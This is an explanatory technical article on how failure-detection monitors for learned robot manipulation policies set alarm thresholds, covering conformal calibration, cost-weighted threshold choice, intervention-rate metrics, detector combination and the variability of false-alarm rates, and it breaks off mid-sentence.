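# Alarm thresholds in robot monitors: how they are calibrated, how they shape intervention results, and what to report

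## What is a robot monitor, and what do intervention metrics measure?

A robot monitor is software that watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be heading for failure. The robots discussed here run on a learned policy, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and the robot's position readings into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which follow written instructions and build on a model trained on images and text. These policies often succeed, but they give no error message when they fail. For example, a robot arm may keep moving after it has dropped the object. The monitor's alarm may stop the robot, start a recovery routine or call a person.

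People who test monitored robots tend to report how often a person or an automated system intervened and how often the task succeeded with that help. Both figures depend on the alarm threshold the testers chose and the data they used to set it.

### From score to intervention

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or timeout. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of when alarms are worth acting on, opens with a simulated rollout in which the arm picks up a block with a loose grasp and the block falls where the gripper can hardly reach it. If the policy carries on, it keeps trying until time runs out. Resetting at that point has a drawback, but the robot then finishes the task sooner.

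To detect failures, the monitor computes a failure score, which it updates during the rollout and which should be higher when a failure is coming. One of the simplest scores that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried measures how long the gripper has gone without moving much. One of their policies, OpenVLA-OFT, acts in chunks of eight time steps. At the end of each chunk, the score resets to zero if the gripper has moved more than a centimetre and rises by one otherwise.

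Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the gripper hovers over the lost block from step 64 onwards, and the score reaches 6 at step 112. The threshold is the score at which the detector counts a warning. If it is 6, the alarm goes off at step 112, 108 steps before the 220-step limit in those experiments. A threshold of 3 would bring the alarm forward to step 88, but it would also set off alarms in good rollouts where the gripper holds still for a careful grasp. A detector may also have a timing condition. If it requires three warnings in a row, the alarm with a threshold of 6 moves to step 128. The threshold and the timing condition together form the trigger rule.

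Without a timing condition, the alarm time has a short definition, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, write as

$$t_{\text{alarm}} = \min\{t : s_t \ge \eta_t\},$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ the threshold, which may change in the course of the rollout. Whatever follows the alarm is the intervention. The detector is the part that computes the score and raises the alarm, while the monitor is the detector plus the response tied to it, so engineers can change the response and leave the detector as it was.

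Monitors base their scores on quite different signals. The method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) checks for inconsistent policy behaviour and stalled progress, and needs no examples of failure. The SAFE detector (Gu et al., 2025) uses a small network trained on a VLA model's internal activations from successful and failed rollouts.

### Good ranking, bad threshold

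A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of rollouts with an alarm among those that would succeed without intervention. Its detection rate is the same share among those that would fail. Interrupting a rollout makes it impossible to see how it would have ended, so both rates are best measured on rollouts where alarms are logged but not acted on.

Each threshold gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which together are its operating point. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds traces a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the usual summary of how good a score is. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, a detector with a perfect AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold it uses. For example,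 if every failure's score peaks between 0.8 and 0.9 and every success's between 0.5 and 0.7, the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.75 separates the two groups without error, but a threshold of 0.6 interrupts a large part of the successes, and at 0.95 the detector never raises an alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had a similar result with a SAFE-style detector, which they judged effective at ranking failures. They set its threshold on validation rollouts so that it would alarm in 5% of the successful ones, but it alarmed in 26.5% of successful new rollouts, averaged over three training runs. The same experiments show why a high AUROC can be misleading. All 262 failures ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed chunks reached an AUROC of 1.000. That score has no practical use, because a threshold high enough to avoid alarms in successful rollouts is reached only after the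 longest of them would have finished.

### Three things called calibration

Researchers use "calibration" to mean at least three different operations, and a monitor that has been through one may not have been through the others.

Sometimes it means making the score a true probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it for a policy that reports a confidence $C$ and either succeeds ($Y=1$) or does not:

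$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for all } c \in [0,1].$$

If a monitor is well calibrated, 80% of the trials with a reported confidence of 80% should succeed. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) aims for this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to rollouts with known outcomes and uses it to turn raw scores into probabilities. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting the rollouts into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across the bins.

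A predictor can have a low ECE even if it can't distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones. Huang and colleagues show this with a dummy predictor that gives every rollout the same confidence, the success rate in the calibration data. Its ECE is 0.017, better than the 0.062 of their own method, VLAConf. But its AUROC is 0.500, which is chance level, against 0.876 for VLAConf, and any threshold on a constant confidence raises an alarm either in every rollout or in none. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (0 or 1), correctly ranks VLAConf as better, with 0.068 against 0.094 for the dummy, where lower is better.

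Even if a detector estimates the probability of success perfectly, someone still has to choose the alarm threshold. If the detector alarms on rollouts with a true 80% chance of success, four in five of those alarms interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded.

Calibration can also mean choosing the threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate, which doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. An engineer collects the scores of successful rollouts, called the calibration set, and sets the threshold so that, for example, 5% of those rollouts cross it. Conformal prediction is a version of this method with a statistical guarantee. The 5% target is called the nominal rate. The realised rate is the false-alarm rate on new rollouts, such as the 26.5% that the SAFE-style detector produced.

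The third operation starts from the time people can spare. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses it in interactive imitation learning, where a robot learns from a human supervisor's corrections. The supervisor chooses $\alpha_h$, the desired proportion of time steps with a request for help. The method estimates the risk of failure in each state the robot has visited and sets the threshold at the $(1-\alpha_h)$ quantile. If $\alpha_h$ is 1%, the riskiest 1% of those states would trigger a request. The quantile covers good and bad states alike, so even a robot that never failed would request help in the riskiest 1%. A second trigger, based on how unfamiliar the state is, has its own threshold at the same quantile. Either trigger is enough, so up to 2% of those states could lead to a request.

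Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, set their threshold in a similar way, at the top 5% of scores, for a simulated car that learns from an expert. The expert, a trained network used in place of a person, supplied 24% of all steps. The threshold determines when a request for help starts, and the request then lasts until the car's action comes close to the expert's. The expert also supervised the first two drives.

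Huang and colleagues also set budgets of 10, 20 and 30%, but as shares of rollouts rather than time steps. Handing over to an expert policy once in each of 10% of 300 rollouts raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while handing over in a random 9% gave 89.7%. They picked the 10% by ranking the complete test rollouts afterwards, which, as they acknowledge, a robot in operation could not do.

### The two standard formulas

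Kim and colleagues define the intervention rate over $N$ rollouts of $T$ steps as

$$\rho_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{I}[m_t = 1],$$

where $m_t = 1$ while an intervention is active (a stop, for example, or a request for help) and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For each rollout, then, one takes the share of time under intervention, and averages these shares. The success rate under intervention is

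$$SR_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[y_i = 1],$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a rollout that ends in success. The name may mislead. The sum runs over all rollouts, including those in which nobody intervened, and a task that a person finished by hand counts for as much as one that the robot did alone.

Kim and colleagues write that evidence from intervention metrics "remains highly sensitive to calibration and threshold selection". They give no figures with that sentence, but a lower threshold produces more alarms and so more time under intervention. If a competent person answers the alarms, success may well rise too, even though the policy has not changed. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that authors report intervention metrics together with the detector specification and the calibration sets. To be useful, the specification needs to include the score, trigger rule, threshold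 value, calibration set and software versions, so that another laboratory can reproduce the alarms.

### One log, several rates

Even when the detector stays the same, the reported intervention rate depends on the unit being counted. In an invented log of 100 rollouts, each 200 steps long, the detector alarms 18 times, at most once per rollout. After each alarm, a person takes over for 40 steps and then gives control back to the policy.

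| What one counts | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with an intervention | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Time under human control | 18 × 40 = 720 of 20,000 steps | 3.6% |
| Changes of control | 18 to the person, 18 back | 36 |

An author could report any of these figures as how often people intervened. The formula of Kim and colleagues gives 3.6%, since 18 rollouts contribute 0.2 each and the other 82 contribute nothing. The figures can also change independently. If the person needs only 20 steps each time, the share of time halves to 1.8% and the other two figures don't change. If the 18 alarms occur in only six rollouts, the share of rollouts drops to 6%, but the share of time and the number of changes of control stay the same. If the response to an alarm is to end the rollout, the share of time is either close to zero or large, depending on whether the steps the robot never took count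 as intervention.

When rollouts differ in length, averaging their shares of human-controlled steps can give a different result from pooling all the steps. Suppose one rollout lasts 100 steps, 40 of them under human control, and another lasts 300 steps with no help. Averaging the two shares, 40% and 0%, gives 20%, while pooling the steps gives 40 out of 400, or 10%. Kim and colleagues average the shares, whereas Cai and colleagues pool the steps.

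Hoque and colleagues try to put the load on the supervisor into one number, the burden

$$B = C \cdot (L + I).$$

Here $C$ is the expected number of switches from robot to human in a rollout, $L$ is the total time lost in switching there and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the human takes per intervention. In the log, with a switching time of 10 steps, the burden is 0.18 × (10 + 40) = 9 steps per rollout. For a supervisor who has to leave other work and needs 200 steps to switch, the burden is 43.2 steps, and halving the length of the interventions only reduces it to 39.6. When switching is slow, the burden depends mainly on the number of interruptions, which can't be read from a share of time.

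### Who pulls the trigger

The burden formula leaves out the time a person spends watching. Hoque and colleagues separate human-gated methods, in which a person observes the robot continuously and decides when to take over, from robot-gated ones, in which the robot's software sends the request. In the invented log, the person was busy for 720 steps plus the switching if a detector raised the alarms, but had to watch all 20,000 steps if they raised the alarms themselves.

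Cai and colleagues tested a human-gated method, PVP, and a robot-gated one, ThriftyDAgger, in their driving simulator, allowing each 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The expert drove for 19% of the steps with PVP and 21% with ThriftyDAgger. Although these intervention rates are similar, the expert's 2,000 steps of attention covered about 9,500 steps of driving with ThriftyDAgger and only 2,000 with PVP.

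Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that frequent or badly timed robot-triggered requests add to the operator's workload, and that late ones can leave a failure beyond repair.

Human supervisors also have something like a threshold, but its value is unknown. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it was learning, and took over when they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in when progress had stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's intended actions in only 51.8 to 69.9% of cases, according to the experimenters' reference measure of action quality. A human-triggered intervention rate therefore has no detector specification to accompany it. The closest equivalent is a description of the instruction the supervisors received, how many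 of them there were, and how much practice they had.

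## How is the alarm threshold set?

A detector's threshold comes from a procedure that another laboratory can repeat with the same data, whereas a human supervisor's threshold can't be observed directly. The data limit which procedures an engineer can use. Successful rollouts alone are enough to cap the false-alarm rate, but trading false alarms against missed failures requires labelled failures as well. If the only constraint is how often people can help, the engineer can set a threshold from recorded scores without knowing how any rollout ended.

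### One threshold for the whole rollout

The simplest rule with a statistical guarantee is the constant conformal threshold. It is one of three options that Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested for FIPER, a detector that needs no examples of failure. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector.
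2. Record the highest failure score in each rollout, $S_i = \max_t s_t$.
3. Sort these $n$ maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and take as the threshold $\eta$ the maximum at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

During operation, the detector raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds $\eta$. The rule uses maxima because a rollout triggers no alarm only if its highest score stays at or below $\eta$. Setting a 5% limit at each step separately would allow far too many false alarms. Over 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

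With 19 rollouts and a 5% target, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. With 18 rollouts, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 maxima. Even the largest is too low to meet the target, because a new successful rollout has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of scoring higher than all 18 calibration rollouts. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), a paper on a monitor for VLA models, uses the same ranking for a different quantity and sets the bound to infinity in this case. With an infinite alarm threshold, a detector would never alarm.

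In general, the target can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$:

| Successful rollouts | Rank used for a 5% target | Average false-alarm rate at that rank | Lowest possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | – | 9.1% |
| 19 | 19th | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 20th | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 99 | 95th | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Calibration sets of the sizes near the top of this table are common. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, calibrated on 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. The FIPER experiments used 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each of two real tasks, and averaged the results over targets from 1% to 10%. With 10 rollouts, 10% is the only whole-number target in that range for which the ranked rule gives a finite threshold. At lower targets, an ordinary quantile function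 still returns a threshold, but it is no higher than the highest of the ten maxima, and no such threshold can bring the average rate under 9.1%.

The "+1" in the rank matters for the same reason. With 20 maxima, it sets the threshold at the 20th smallest instead of the 19th, which is the ordinary 95% quantile. A new successful rollout exceeds the 19th with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

### Why the bound holds

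The proof takes a few lines. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the maxima of the calibration rollouts and $S_{n+1}$ the maximum of a new successful one. Assume that the $n+1$ rollouts are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The rank $R$ of the new rollout among all $n+1$ is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$, with ties broken at random. If $R \le k$, at most $k-1$ calibration maxima rank below the new one, so it can't exceed the $k$-th smallest of them, which is $\eta$. Therefore

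$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1} \le \eta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}(R \le k) \;=\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

and the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score, so even a useless score meets the target. The bound covers successful rollouts only, and Römer and colleagues note that a similar result for failures would require failure data. The rule finds the lowest threshold that its ranking supports for the chosen target, but it does not control the detection rate at that threshold.

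The proof assumes that the score is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration rollouts. FIPER trained part of its detector on the same rollouts it used for calibration. It reports that this worked well in its experiments, but that the bound strictly requires separate sets.

The alarm must also sound only when the score is above the threshold. The formula in the previous section also sounds it when the score equals the threshold, which makes a negligible difference for a continuous score but not for a counter. For instance, if the threshold is six stalled chunks, the largest maximum among 19 rollouts, many other good rollouts may also peak at exactly six, and all of them would set off the alarm.

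The probability in the proof is an average over both calibration sets and new rollouts, so the threshold computed from any one calibration set can have an actual rate well above $\alpha$.

### A threshold that follows the task

Scores usually vary during a good rollout. A policy may be more uncertain during a grasp than while the arm moves through open space, and a constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp. A time-varying band instead compares each score with what is normal at that step. FIPER (Römer et al.) takes this method from functional conformal prediction, which treats a whole curve as one observation.

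The engineer splits the successful rollouts into two parts. The $n_1$ rollouts in part $A$ give the average score at each step:

$$\mu(t) = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in A} s_i(t).$$

For each of the $n_2$ rollouts in part $B$, the engineer then finds the largest deviation from that average,

$$D_i = \max_t \frac{|s_i(t) - \mu(t)|}{w(t)},$$

where $w(t)$ is a positive function that sets the shape of the band. If it is constant, the band is equally wide throughout. A function that follows the usual spread of scores makes the band wider where good rollouts differ more. Sorting the deviations and taking the one at rank $\lceil (n_2+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ gives a multiplier $q$, and the threshold is

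$$\eta_t = \mu(t) + q\,w(t).$$

If the average score is 2 at step 10 and 6 at step 50, during the grasp, and the band reaches 3 above the average, the threshold is 5 at step 10 and 9 at step 50. A score of 7 at step 10 would then set off an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 9.

The same ranking argument applies here because, once part $A$ has fixed the average curve, each rollout in part $B$ and each new rollout has a single number, $D$. A new successful rollout therefore leaves the band at some step with probability at most $\alpha$. The detector ignores exits through the bottom because only high scores indicate trouble, and this can only reduce false alarms. The absolute value in the formula still counts dips below the average when setting the width, so the threshold may be higher than the target requires.

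Splitting the data leaves fewer rollouts for each part. Dividing twenty successes equally leaves ten to set the width, which is too few for a 5% target. Dividing ten leaves five, and the lowest possible target is then 1/6, or 17%. Rollouts also differ in pace. If the robot grasps at step 40 in one rollout and at step 60 in another, the slower rollout reaches its peak score after the average has fallen. Its deviation is large even though nothing is wrong, and a few such rollouts in part $B$ raise the whole band. Successful rollouts also end at different times, so the engineer has to decide how finished rollouts count towards the average at later steps.

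FIPER's third option is easier to compute. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each step and sets

$$\eta_t = \mu(t) + z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(t),$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, about 1.64 for a 5% target. This looks like the band, but it limits false alarms at each step separately and not over the rollout, so it has no bound on the false-alarm rate as defined here. It is nevertheless the option behind FIPER's main results, because it did best on a measure that rewards early alarms. "Calibrated at 95%" can therefore describe a 5% limit per rollout or per step, and only the formula shows which.

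### Using labelled failures

A threshold set on successes alone may be needlessly high or low for the failures that occur. If the calibration set also contains failed rollouts, an engineer can measure both error rates at every candidate threshold. A common criterion is Youden's $J$, which comes from medical testing:

$$J(\eta) = D(\eta) - F(\eta),$$

where $D$ is now the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The engineer tries each threshold and keeps the one with the highest $J$. This is the same as maximising balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, because that average equals $(1+J)/2$.

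Youden's $J$ treats a percentage point of false alarms as exactly as bad as a percentage point of missed failures. Lyu and colleagues wanted fewer interruptions and used a weighted version,

$$J_\beta(\eta) = D(\eta) - \beta F(\eta), \qquad \beta = 2.$$

The weight $\beta$ on false alarms can change which threshold is chosen. For example, a hypothetical threshold with 90% detection and 20% false alarms has a $J$ of 0.70, while another with 75% detection and 8% false alarms has 0.67, so the first is chosen. With $\beta = 2$, the values become 0.50 and 0.59, and the second is chosen.

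SentryVLA scores the VLA model's internal state by its Mahalanobis distance from the states recorded in demonstrations and successful runs, which allows for how much those states normally vary. Lyu and colleagues took the highest distance in each labelled rollout, tried thresholds at a series of quantiles, and found the best $J_\beta$ at the 0.85 quantile, a distance of 8.16. They report that stopping rollouts at this threshold lowered overall task success by only 0.006.

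In 600 simulated rollouts with the VLA model $\pi_0$, the 0.85-quantile threshold of 8.16 flagged 3 of the 341 successes (a 0.9% false-alarm rate) and 156 of the 259 failures (a 60% detection rate). The 0.85 quantile should therefore not be read as a 15% false-alarm rate. The flagged rollouts included all 65 cases that Lyu and colleagues classed as unsafe. Failures among the rollouts allowed to continue fell from 259 to 103 only because the monitor removed the other failing rollouts. It did not rescue any of them, and completed tasks fell from 341 to 338.

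Lyu and colleagues also tried the monitor on a real robot arm, with the target object placed out of reach. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in safety system stopped the robot in all 20 trials. When the monitor was running, it paused the robot before the safety system did in 16 of 20 trials. Because no trial could succeed, the experiment tests detection but not false alarms.

Rules like these require failures, which can be dangerous to produce on a real robot, and the failures an engineer collects may not resemble later ones. Römer and colleagues give both as reasons for calibrating FIPER on successes alone. Small samples also make the best threshold unstable. With ten failures, each one changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. The highest $J$ found in a search also tends to exceed the $J$ that the same threshold achieves on new rollouts, so fresh test rollouts give a fairer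 figure.

### From a weight to a cost

The choice of $\beta$ is easier to judge when translated into costs. Let $p$ be the failure prevalence, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a missed failure. The expected cost of errors per rollout is

$$C(\eta) = (1-p)\,F(\eta)\,c_F + p\,\bigl(1-D(\eta)\bigr)\,c_M.$$

An engineer who knows these quantities can compute $C$ for each threshold and take the lowest. Dividing by $p\,c_M$ shows that this gives the same threshold as maximising $D - \beta F$ with

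$$\beta = \frac{(1-p)\,c_F}{p\,c_M}.$$

A fixed $\beta$ therefore weights false alarms against missed failures differently for policies that fail at different rates. Of the 600 rollouts with $\pi_0$, 43% failed, so $\beta = 2$ counts a false alarm about 1.5 times as heavily as a missed failure. Lyu and colleagues also collected 600 rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT, of which 26 failed. For those rollouts, the same $\beta$ would count a missed failure 11 times as heavily as a false alarm. The plain $J$ has the same problem, since it is the case $\beta = 1$.

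Engineers can rarely put exact numbers on $c_F$ and $c_M$, but they can often estimate a rough ratio. A task where the robot might drop a sponge needs a different threshold from one where it might break a glass, even if the detector and the robot are the same. The formula leaves out whether responding to a correct alarm helps, which can matter more than either $c_F$ or $c_M$.

### Starting from people's time

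A budget rule sets the alarm threshold according to how many requests for help people can handle. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), the budget controls only how often requests begin, and a separate pair of thresholds controls when they end.

Hoque and colleagues return control to the robot only when the estimated risk falls below the median of past values and the robot's proposed action is close to what the person is doing. The wide gap between the conditions for starting and ending an intervention prevents control from switching back and forth when the risk hovers around a single threshold. Thermostats use the same technique, which engineers call hysteresis.

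In a simulated task where the robot threads a ring over a cylinder, Hoque and colleagues set the budget to 1%. Unfamiliar states caused switches to the person at a rate of 1.15%, and risky states at 0.79%. Some deviation from the budget is expected because the thresholds come from states the robot has already visited, while the policy keeps learning and reaches new ones.

People spent much more than 1% of the time helping. In successful training episodes, the person supplied an average of 43.6 actions and the robot 60.0, so the person was in control for 42% of the steps. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, triggered 3.89 requests for help per episode, compared with 0.88 for ThriftyDAgger, but required only 19.8 human actions. Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on how burdensome each interruption is. A budget stated as "1%" is of little use for planning staff time unless the length of the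 interventions is also reported.

This rule doesn't aim for any particular false-alarm or detection rate. If the policy gets worse, the budget limits requests for help just when more help is needed. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary, for example by being lower at night, when fewer operators are available.

### Waiting for more than one warning

A shadow or a brief camera glitch can cause a single high score, so many detectors wait for further evidence. The strictest rule requires $m$ scores in a row above the threshold. Adding this rule to an existing threshold can only remove or delay alarms, so a bound on the false-alarm rate still holds. But the false-alarm rate then falls below its target, and the detector misses failures it could have caught.

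It is better to recalibrate with the condition in place. The score exceeds the threshold $m$ times in a row exactly when the lowest of the last $m$ scores exceeds it. The engineer can therefore define a new score,

$$u_t = \min(s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_{t-m+1}),$$

and apply the conformal procedure to $u_t$ instead of $s_t$.

Suppose a successful rollout has the scores 2, 9, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2 and holds the rank that sets the threshold, with or without the condition. Its highest score is 9, so the threshold without the condition is 9. For $m = 3$, the lowest values in each run of three consecutive scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2, so the highest $u_t$ is 4, and that becomes the threshold with the condition. A failing rollout with scores 3, 5, 6, 6, 7 would never cross a threshold of 9, but the alarm would sound at the fourth score with a threshold of 4 and three exceedances required. Adding the condition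 while keeping the threshold at 9 would be the worst of the three choices, because an alarm would then require three consecutive scores above 9.

Requiring $m$ warnings delays the alarm by at least $m-1$ checks after the first exceedance. A failure that ends sooner, such as a collision, may never produce enough warnings.

FIPER instead adds up the most recent scores in a sliding window. Unlike a rule that requires several consecutive scores above the threshold, this sum can trigger an alarm because of one very high score. The window contains fewer scores at the start of a rollout, so the sum starts low and a constant threshold is less sensitive there. In the experiments of Römer and colleagues, detectors that looked only at the current step flagged most of the successful rollouts. With a window, they raised far fewer false alarms and detected failures only slightly later. This comparison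 used the per-step threshold, which is especially sensitive to isolated spikes.

A detector can also add up all scores since the start. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) does this with STAC, a score that measures how much a policy's planned actions change from one planning step to the next. The total can reveal a policy that is slightly erratic all the time, which a threshold on single values would miss. Because the total never falls, its maximum is its final value, so the paper sets the threshold at a quantile of the final totals of successful rollouts. However, a total also grows with the length of the rollout. When Römer and colleagues compared totals with sliding windows, the totals were sometimes more accurate but gave much later alarms, and they worked best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes. Like the elapsed-time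 score in the previous section, the totals distinguished failures largely by their duration.

### Combining two detectors

Many monitors run two detectors, and the false-alarm rate then depends on how their warnings are combined. Suppose each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If either one can stop the robot, the combined rate is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, which occurs when the two never give a false alarm in the same rollout. If the detectors are independent, it is 9.75%. If both must warn, the combined rate is at most 5%, because every joint alarm is also an alarm from each detector. With independent detectors it is 0.25%, or lower if both must warn at the same step.

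FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores exceed their thresholds at the same step. One score measures how unfamiliar the observations, such as camera images, are. A small network is trained on observations from successful rollouts to reproduce the output of a second, randomly initialised network, and its errors grow on observations unlike those in training. The other score measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do. FIPER samples a batch of possible action sequences from the policy, sorts the actions for each future time step into bins and computes their entropy, which is high when the actions are spread over many bins. Variance would be less suitable because it would also be high for a policy that isn't confused but can grasp an object equally well from the left or the right.

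Römer and colleagues combine the two warnings because each can have a harmless cause. A policy may cope with an unfamiliar object, and its actions may be briefly uncertain in a rollout that goes well. In their tests with the conformal band, requiring both warnings gave a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Requiring only one gave 98% and 82%, respectively. Both false-alarm rates are far above the nominal targets of 1% to 10%, but the test rollouts included deliberately altered scenes, which the bound doesn't cover.

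Agia and colleagues made the opposite choice in their monitor, Sentinel, where either detector can stop the robot. STAC detects erratic behaviour, while a vision-language model checks the video for a robot that moves consistently but makes no progress on the task. A robot that smoothly puts an object in the wrong place would set off only the second alarm, so a monitor that required both would miss the failure. Sentinel detected 18% more failures than either detector alone. Which rule is better depends on whether the detectors look for different failures or for different signs of the same failure.

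An engineer who wants a 5% bound for a monitor that raises an alarm when either of two detectors does can give each detector a target of 2.5%. Each detector then needs at least 39 successful calibration rollouts, though both can use the same ones. Calibrating the combination directly is less wasteful. The engineer divides each detector's score by a fixed scale, takes the larger result at every step, and applies the conformal rule to it. If the monitor needs both warnings, the engineer takes the smaller result instead. The scales must come from other data, or the calibration rollouts would help define their own score.

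Sentinel can't use this method as it stands, because its vision-language model answers only "ok" or "failure" and gives no score to rank. Agia's thesis states a bound for STAC alone, so finding the false-alarm rate of the whole monitor requires measuring it on successful rollouts. The model's prompt includes the elapsed time and the time limit, and changing the prompt would require a new measurement.

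## Does a 5% false-alarm target give 5% false alarms?

The conformal bound holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but a deployed robot uses one threshold from one calibration set. If that threshold is too low by chance, it stays too low for every rollout until someone recalibrates.

### The luck of one calibration set

Suppose an engineer with a 5% target collects 19 successful rollouts and sets the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. The false-alarm rate will exceed 10% if all 19 rollouts stayed below the score that exactly 10% of all successful rollouts would exceed. Each does so with probability 0.9, so the chance is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. About one in seven engineers who follow the procedure correctly will therefore get a detector with more than twice the intended false-alarm rate.

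The argument works for any rank. Let $F$ be the true false-alarm rate at a threshold set at rank $k$ of $n$ maxima. $F$ is greater than $x$ when at most $n-k$ of the calibration maxima lie above the score that a share $x$ of successes would exceed, so for continuous scores

$$\mathbb{P}(F > x) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{j} x^j (1-x)^{n-j}.$$

This means that $F$ follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

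$$F \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[F] = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}.$$

The mean is the average rate from the previous section. The rest of the distribution gives the spread around it:

| Successful rollouts | Rank used | Average rate | Chance of a true rate above 5% | Chance of a true rate above 10% | Rate that 1 in 20 calibration sets exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th | 5.0% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
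| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 27.9% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| 99 | 95th | 5.0% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 9.0% |

The true false-alarm rate is more likely to be above 5% with 99 calibration rollouts than with 19, but much less likely to be far above it. With 19, half of all calibration sets give a rate below 3.6%, and a few give very high rates that bring the average up to 5%. The standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points with 19 rollouts and 2.2 with 99. Halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many rollouts.

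Some engineers will want to be 95% confident that their particular detector's false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This requires at least 59 successful rollouts, because $0.95^{59}$ is 4.8%, and with exactly 59 the threshold must be the highest maximum. With 99 rollouts, the threshold rises from the 95th maximum to the 98th, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2% but may cause the detector to miss more failures.

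### Nineteen rollouts per surgical task

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, calibrated their detector, FoMo-FD, with 19 rollouts per task. FoMo-FD uses a network trained on successful demonstrations to model how the camera image changes after the robot's commands. Its failure score is high when the resulting image is unlikely under that model. They tested it on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks with a real surgical research robot (retracting synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt).

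For each task and camera, they set the threshold at the largest of the 19 maxima to target a 5% false-alarm rate. They used the correct rank and kept the calibration rollouts separate from the test rollouts. Even so, each threshold has a 13.5% chance of an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. With four tasks and four separate calibration sets, there is a 44% chance that this happens for at least one task.

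A test with few rollouts may not reveal it. Huang and colleagues had 20 successful test rollouts per task. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD raised two false alarms in the ring task and none in the other three, which makes 2 in 80, or 2.5%. The 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works well with small samples, gives an idea of how little such counts can settle:

| False alarms in successful test rollouts | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
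|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 2 of 80 | 2.5% | 0.7% to 8.7% |
| 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

One false alarm in 20 successful rollouts matches the 5% target exactly, but a detector that interrupts nearly a quarter of good rollouts could also produce that result. Pooling the four tasks narrows the confidence interval, but the pooled rate averages over four thresholds, and a surgeon who uses the robot only for the ring task needs the rate for that task.

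Chance in calibration and chance in testing add up, and the ranking argument covers both at once. If the 19 calibration rollouts and the 20 test rollouts are exchangeable, four or more false alarms occur when the four highest of all 39 maxima belong to test rollouts. The probability is

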